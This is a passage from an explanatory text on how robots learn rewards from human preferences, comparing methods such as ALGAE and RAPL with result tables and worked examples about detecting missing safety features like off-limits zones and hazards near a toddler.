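In nine simulated scenarios, robots trained with the new lists tended to succeed more often than robots trained with the old ones, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. A real four-legged robot learned from demonstrations of avoiding a drill to avoid a laptop as well. Most failures came from the captioning software, which sometimes detected an object but couldn't describe it.

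The researchers also asked 12 people to compare describing a preference in words with correcting a list of features by hand. Participants found describing it much less frustrating and less effortful. For preferences that a language model can hardly guess, such as a favourite food, the robot also performed better when the person was asked than when it relied on a list without preferences.

All of these lists have limited vocabularies. The simulated scenarios offered up to 48 objects and 17 colours and textures. A language model choosing from such a list could mark "knife" as relevant, but not the knife's distance from the counter's edge. To test an encoder, developers could let the model propose features freely, then have people label kitchens for each one. The model would probably propose sharp objects near the edge, because they are a common hazard. It is less likely to account for one particular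 toddler's ability to open the lower drawers.

### Finding a missing feature after the fact

A developer can also wait for signs that a feature is missing. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how long a trip takes, and the chance of a person choosing a route is proportional to exp(reward), a common model of imperfect human choices. If the reward is minus the number of seconds, a person choosing between a 10-second route across the play mat and a 12-second route around it has a 12% chance of taking the longer one. The chance of three people in a row doing so is about 1 in 600. If that happened, the robot could also conclude that people like slow trips. But if people choose the faster route whenever both are safe, that explanation fails, and a missing feature becomes much more likely.

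The watering robot's designers automated this kind of check in a method called ALGAE. It learns a reward from the known features, works out the best movement under that reward and compares it with a human demonstration. If the two differ too much, the method shows both to GPT-4o, which proposes one feature that could explain the difference and writes code to calculate it. The method then adds this feature and learns the reward again, repeating the process until the movements match.

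Peng and colleagues tested the learned rewards in new scenes, where the relevant object was in a different place or the robot had a different goal. The table shows some of the results for moved objects, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible movement) to 1 (the best).

| Method | Avoid the stove | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright | Avoid the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
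| Language model lists all features at once | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Language model lists features and sets weights | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reward learned from the full state | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random movement | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Learning from the full state was hardly better than moving at random, even though the full state contains the positions of everything relevant. Listing all features at once helped, but the lists tended to include many irrelevant ones. Adding features only when a demonstration required them worked much better for the stove and the laptop, but only slightly better for keeping the cup upright and no better for avoiding the person.

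The experiment avoided part of the circularity by comparing movements in terms of the true features to decide whether a feature was still missing. No real robot would have those features, but Peng and colleagues say that a person could make this judgment instead. They also say that the method works only when the language model's assumptions about the task match what the person wants.

A more basic limit is that a missing feature can be detected only when someone acts on it. If no trip has included a possible shortcut across the mat, the fastest route has always been safe, and a reward based on time alone explains every demonstration. The robot will first encounter the problem when the furniture moves and a shortcut appears.

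### Letting preferences define similarity

The methods so far require either someone to name the relevant features or people to judge similarity in general. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids both by using people's preferences to define what counts as similar. Its method is called RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning).

In principle, they would like an encoder that agrees with a person on every possible triplet of videos. Since there are infinitely many, RAPL uses a small sample. A person sees three videos of the robot and ranks them from best to worst, i, j, k. Training treats the ranking as a statement about similarity, namely that i is closer to j than to k. It adjusts the encoder to make such rankings probable under

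P = exp(−d(i, j)) / [exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))].

If the distances are 1 and 3, for example, the ranking has a probability of 88%. The distance d comes from *optimal transport*, which matches the frames of one video with those of another so that the total difference between the representations of matched frames is as small as possible.

The same matching then provides the reward. RAPL compares the robot's video with a demonstration that the person likes, and each frame's reward is minus the cost of matching it to the demonstration:

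reward(t) = − Σ over t′ of μ(t, t′) · c(t, t′).

Here c(t, t′) is the difference between the representations of the robot's frame t and the demonstration's frame t′, and μ(t, t′) is how much of frame t the matching assigns to frame t′. All human rankings are therefore used to train the representation rather than a separate reward model.

### The off-limits zone

One task closely resembles the trip across the play mat. A simulated robot pushes an object to a goal, and the person wants it to stay out of an off-limits zone. The true reward is

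r = −(distance from object to goal) − 2 · [object too close to the zone],

where the bracket is 1 if the object is within a safety distance of the zone and 0 otherwise. An object 0.4 from the goal but inside the zone has a reward of −2.4, while one 1.2 from the goal and outside the zone has a reward of −1.2.

Tian and colleagues compared RAPL with an encoder trained on 500 demonstrations to represent task progress. The encoder's reward increases as the representation of the current image gets closer to that of the goal. It gave high rewards to videos in which the object moved through the off-limits zone, because the object was getting closer to the goal. The encoder captured most of the task but not whether the object stayed out of the zone, which is the one distinction that makes the behaviour unacceptable.

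With 150 rankings, RAPL gave low rewards to these videos. Robots trained with its reward succeeded about 80% of the time, roughly as often as robots trained with the true reward. They also learned faster, reaching 70% success after 10 rounds of training instead of 100. In a second task, the person wanted the robot to push two objects to the goal together rather than one at a time. Robots trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about 60% of the time, again close to the rate with the true reward.

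The comparison is clearer in a more realistic simulation of a robot arm. In the grouping task, RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, while no other learned reward got much above 10%. With only 25 rankings, RAPL still succeeded 45% of the time. In a harder version, the arm had to group the rectangular blocks and ignore the cubes and all the colours. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, while the others stayed around 10%.

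The researchers also measured the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one over 100 videos. For the middle column, the encoders that used rankings were trained on videos of one model of arm, and the test used videos of another.

| Method | Grouping | Grouping with a different arm | Grouping with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Reward predicted directly from the same rankings | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
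| Encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images (MVP) | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| MVP, trained further on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet classifier | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Encoder trained on videos with descriptions (R3M) | 0.03 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

The last four methods also calculate the reward by optimal transport, so the difference from RAPL must come from the representation. RAPL starts from the same kind of network as the one in the ImageNet row and trains only a final linear layer. The frozen part must therefore already have contained much of the relevant information, but the original distances gave it too little weight. The linear transformations that Muttenthaler and colleagues learned from the THINGS judgments had a similar effect.

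This is some of the strongest evidence that agreement on what determines the reward matters more than general visual quality. But Tian and colleagues didn't measure overall similarity to people for any of these encoders, so it doesn't show that an encoder can score high on human similarity and still fail. The videos were also ranked by a program that used the true reward, and real people would make more mistakes.

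It also helped that the researchers chose videos so that low, medium and high rewards were about equally common, which they did to avoid biasing the encoder. A developer who doesn't know the reward can't do this. RAPL doesn't require anyone to name the relevant feature, but people still have to see videos that differ in it. If only 1% of ordinary videos showed a violation, 150 random triplets would include about four or five with a violation, and training might have little effect on how the encoder represents the zone.

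### From simulated to real rankings

A follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, December 2024), used real people and real robots. The robots had first learned three tasks by imitation: picking up a bag of chips, picking up a cup, and putting a fork in a bowl. The robot often squeezed the bag in the middle, which could crush the chips, but the user wanted it to hold the bag by the edges.

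Collecting 200 rankings for one of these tasks takes about a day. The researchers instead trained RAPL on 20 human rankings, used its reward to generate many more, and trained the robot's policy directly on these synthetic rankings. They report that this required a fifth as much human preference data and aligned the robot's behaviour with the user's preferences.

This makes the method much more practical, but also less likely to catch a rare hazard. If each ranking compares three videos and 1% of videos show a violation, there is a 55% chance that 20 rankings include no violation (0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55). The synthetic rankings can't make up for this because they come from the same representation, so if it lacks the hazard, thousands of extra rankings will repeat the error. This is less of a concern in the chip task, because the robot made the mistake often enough for people to see it.

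### How many distinctions should a test cover?

A narrow test can miss hazards that nobody thought of. Suppose developers check whether an encoder represents knives near the edge, hot pans and the play mat. The encoder could pass all three tests and still give a bottle of juice and a bottle of bleach nearly the same representation.

General similarity judgments have the advantage that they aren't limited to distinctions a designer thought to list. People may well group the juice with other drinks and the bleach with other cleaning products. A model's failure to separate the two would barely change its overall score, but a developer who looks at the items with the lowest agreement might notice it. This is a good reason to collect broad similarity data even when the average is weak evidence about safety.

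Making the list longer brings back the averaging problem if developers combine the results into a single score. Suppose an encoder represents every listed feature perfectly except one, which it doesn't represent at all. If all features count equally, its average score is 80% with five features and 98% with 50. Developers can avoid this by reporting each feature separately and looking at the lowest score.

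Testing each feature separately requires labelled examples for each one, including enough of the rare kind. Testing more features also produces more false alarms from noise. If each of 50 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but detecting real problems then takes more data. It therefore makes sense to prioritize features whose loss could cause serious harm.

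The list of features used to test an encoder can be longer than the list a robot uses to learn its reward. ALGAE's results suggest that including irrelevant features in a reward is harmful, because the robot may give them weight by accident. Including an irrelevant feature in a test only requires some extra labels and may cause a false alarm. Developers can therefore test for bleach, open drawers and pets even if they doubt that all of these will matter to a particular family.

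### When the user or the situation changes

A family's reward can change quickly. A couple without children may not care whether a knife is near the edge of the counter. If their robot learns an encoder from their preferences, the encoder won't be trained to represent this distinction. When a friend visits with a toddler, the distinction starts to matter. Feedback about the new reward may come too late, or the frozen encoder may be unable to use it.

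Methods like RAPL are weak here because they fit the encoder to one person's preferences. Tian and colleagues found that the reward still worked when the robot's body changed, and in one simulated task the success rate rose to about 80% with a robot better suited to pushing. But this doesn't test whether the reward works when the person or the preference changes. The evidence is better for SIRL, whose encoder worked for people who hadn't contributed to its training and for many simulated rewards. Its broader similarity judgments encourage the encoder to keep features that don't matter to the current reward.

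Developers can also prepare for changes by calculating wᵀCw for several likely rewards before they deploy the robot. For the couple above, Robot A would have no error as long as safety had a weight of zero. With the toddler in the house and safety at four times the weight of the other features, it would miss 31% of the variance in the reward. The calculation covers only the human features that developers measured, so if a change introduces something else, such as a guest's nut allergy, they need new labels and a new test.
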